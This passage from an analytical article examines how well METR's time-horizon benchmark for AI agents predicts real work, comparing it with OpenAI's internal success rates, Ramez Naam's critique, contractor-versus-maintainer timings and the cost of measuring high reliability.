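At that rate, agents' success rate on a research paper with ten factors would be more than 50 percentage points below their rate on an average task of the same length. Few agents would still succeed often enough to be useful after a drop that large. But the suite has no tasks with ten factors, so nobody knows whether each added factor would still lower the success rate by the same amount. The calculation also assumes that all factors are equally harmful, which is unlikely.

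METR then compared progress on the messier and cleaner halves of its tasks and found similar trends in both. Messiness seemed to lower success without slowing improvement. This is decent evidence that agents weren't improving only on the tidiest problems. It is weaker evidence about office work, because even the messier half is tidy by comparison, and a task with a messiness score of five still lacks 11 of the 16 messiness features.

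### Contractors and maintainers

For the second check, METR used issues (requests to fix or change a program) from its own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the people who maintain the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

This supports METR's decision to define task length by how long a newcomer takes. Work that takes a contractor two hours takes a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. A manager who applied a two-hour horizon directly to the team's own two-hour jobs would therefore badly overestimate what the agent could take over. The range comes from one organisation's code, so it is only a rough guide to other projects.

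One of the issues required adding simple comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores) to ten files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes, but the models failed in all 30 runs.

Writing comments for ten files looks like one easy step repeated ten times. If writing each comment were like an atomic action, a model with 98% accuracy per step would finish all ten files 82% of the time. A model with 79% accuracy per file would still finish 10% of the time, and would have only a 4% chance of failing all of 30 independent runs.

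So either the models were far less accurate on each file than their SWAA scores suggest, or all ten comments depended on something the models didn't know. A maintainer knows what future readers need to be told and what a colleague would accept, but a newcomer has to work this out from the code. A wrong guess would spoil every file and probably every run, which fits METR's finding that repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way. The 30 failures don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that an easy action can be hard in an unfamiliar project, a difficulty that counting the actions in a job would not have revealed.

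### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's reported October success rates for agents working alone were 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The tasks were work that researchers actually wanted done. For an earlier set of figures, according to the company's September post, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and task lengths were estimates of how long a human would take. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

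These rates depend heavily on human help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeed at 60% of tasks but need help with more than half of those, they complete fewer than 30% of all tasks alone.

The classifier may also count some failures as successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the rates in either direction, but it probably removes a larger share of open-ended work, where success is hardest to judge.

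Researchers also choose what to delegate, whereas every agent in METR's suite faces the same tasks. When OpenAI published the November figures on the 18th, it warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Such changes can raise the overall success rate even if the agents don't improve. For example, if researchers delegated only the monitoring of training runs (79% success) and the writing of code to serve models (25%), raising the share of monitoring from 30% to 50% would lift the overall rate from 41% to 52%.

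The bias can also go the other way, because people tend to give agents harder work as they come to trust them. Success rates vary less across broader categories, but still noticeably. TechRadar reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark

The writer Ramez Naam makes the most direct use of these figures against METR's chart in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's research tasks, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model.

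Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's figures with the benchmark horizons expected from current models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The expected horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

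Some of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview has the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows, at four hours, which is 15 times his OpenAI figure. But Mythos Preview dates from early 2026, so the gap for the models in use by October is probably more than 15-fold.

METR's description of its measure accounts for much of the rest. Naam mentions that METR knew experts could be up to ten times faster than its generally skilled programmers, but argues that this is far too little to explain gaps of 33 and 41. On METR's own code, however, contractors took up to 18 times as long as people who knew the project, and dividing the gaps by 18 leaves a factor of only about two. This correction applies only if OpenAI's time estimates are also for people who know the project, and OpenAI's September post mentions only the time "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates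 were for a newcomer, nearly all of the gap remains.

The choice of success rate also matters. A rough calculation, which is neither OpenAI's nor Naam's, fits METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks. It uses the geometric midpoint of each group's time range as the task length, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the first group and 5 hours 40 minutes for the second.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
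|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's rate for models since 2023, while the 80% horizon hardly moves. Naam's claim that progress on the 80% horizon was slow between June and October fits this pattern, but it would be misleading as a description of progress at 50%.

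The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about seven times the horizon implied by OpenAI's October figures. That ratio is well within the range of differences METR found between contractors and maintainers.

The implied 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would increase by only six minutes. The close match with Naam's figure may therefore be a coincidence.

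A widening gap between the two horizons is still plausible. If agents master some kinds of work but remain poor at others, their curve flattens, so the 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon grows more slowly.

Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can close even a large gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or less than two years at METR's rate since 2023. But that delay stays the same only if horizons on real work grow as fast as those on the benchmark, and his data for the 80% success rate suggests they don't.

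Agents have done better on some jobs than their time horizons would suggest. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and moved a very large game to a new platform, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. She describes these jobs as very well specified. An agent writing a C compiler can keep finding errors to fix by compiling known programs and checking whether they run correctly. Making a research tool "more useful" might take a person only an afternoon, but the request provides no such check. An agent could therefore succeed at the compiler and fail at the much shorter task, and a single time horizon would not describe both results.

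### Judgment without quick feedback

According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review sees the central question as how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has greatly improved AI's coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

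In METR's November update, models did poorly at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, both of which require judgment. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks.

The scores for philosophical arguments are the stronger of the two results because they come with a human comparison. A count of zero useful evaluations gives little idea of how far the models are from success, and the same was true of GPT-3's zero on HCAST. A design that needs one correction and a design that makes no sense both count as useless. The test can't distinguish between models or show gradual progress until some models produce a few useful designs.

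METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The researchers are better value than the agent only above that budget.

The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 82 recorded steps since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind the records. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

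Six models then tried to improve on an advanced record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that a 1.5% gain is equivalent to about 24 hours of human work, a considerable achievement on a program that experts had already optimised for nearly two years. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so people gave better value on budgets above $3,300.

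The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. An HCAST task leaves out much of this work, because its author knows that a solution exists and roughly what it should achieve. A researcher has to decide whether to spend another day on an idea without knowing whether it can work. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original.

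### What people still do around the agents

OpenAI's account of its own research suggests that people still make most of the larger choices. In its September breakdown of what agents wrote, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the text. Infobae reports that in November the researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, credited people with every idea they considered central.

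Some of the pretraining researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts rely on the researchers' memories, and people may well remember their own contributions best. One interviewee had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

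METR's suite tests only the agent's choice of how to reach a goal, since METR has already chosen the goal and written the scoring program. Lee points out that in a workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, and the goal can change during the project. People may also disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

The difference between contractors and maintainers also shrinks over the life of a project, as new employees slowly learn the code. METR's agents start every attempt from scratch, so a newcomer's time is the right comparison for a first task. By the fiftieth task in the same project, an employee works at a maintainer's speed, while an agent that has kept no useful notes is still a newcomer. The suite can't show how well an agent would learn from the first 49 tasks.

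How much supervision agents need depends on their ability to notice their own mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of the jobs that take a person two hours, and the person redoes the failures. If checking each result takes ten minutes, the person spends an average of 70 minutes per job, well under two hours. If the mistakes are so hard to find that checking takes an hour and a half, the average is two and a half hours, and the person would be faster working alone. The agent has the same 50% horizon in both cases. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it at a larger scale, which suggests that some of their work is closer to the second case.

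METR's suite doesn't test coordination at all, though it has become a large part of working with agents. Infobae reports that each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and that two-thirds of them ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Someone has to divide the work so that the agents don't undo each other's changes, and then combine the results. METR noted in February that developers who run several agents at once are also harder to study, because it is no longer clear how long each task takes them.

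Agents can be very valuable without doing any of this alone. In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The researchers chose the goals and checked the results themselves, so their preference is evidence of usefulness but little evidence of autonomy.

### Why the suite can't show 99% reliability

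A success rate of 50% is a low standard for work that nobody checks. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's headline chart leaves out reliability, which he regards as the main problem with generative AI. He points out that there is no data for success rates of 95% or 99%.

To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at 99% or more of a certain kind of task, a tester needs it to pass about 299 different tasks without a failure. An agent with a 99% success rate would do that just under 5% of the time (0.99^299). TH1.1 has only 228 tasks, and an agent that passed all 31 of the tasks that take eight hours or more could still fail nearly one in ten similar tasks.

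At METR's costs for the first suite, timing people on 300 eight-hour tasks would cost about $1 million, excluding writing the tasks and running the agents.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of the scoring programs reject correct answers, a perfect agent scores 98% and looks like one that fails one job in 50. Faults at this rate hardly affect a 50% horizon, but for a 99% horizon they exceed the 1% failure rate the tester wants to measure. METR found scoring errors in some of its own tasks when it revised the suite.

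Even a sound measurement of a 99% success rate would not show whether the agent fails unpredictably once in every 100 attempts at any task or always fails at one kind of task that makes up 1% of the suite. In the second case, a user could learn not to give the agent that kind of task. But if such tasks make up a tenth of the user's work, the agent will fail on that work ten times as often as it did in the test.
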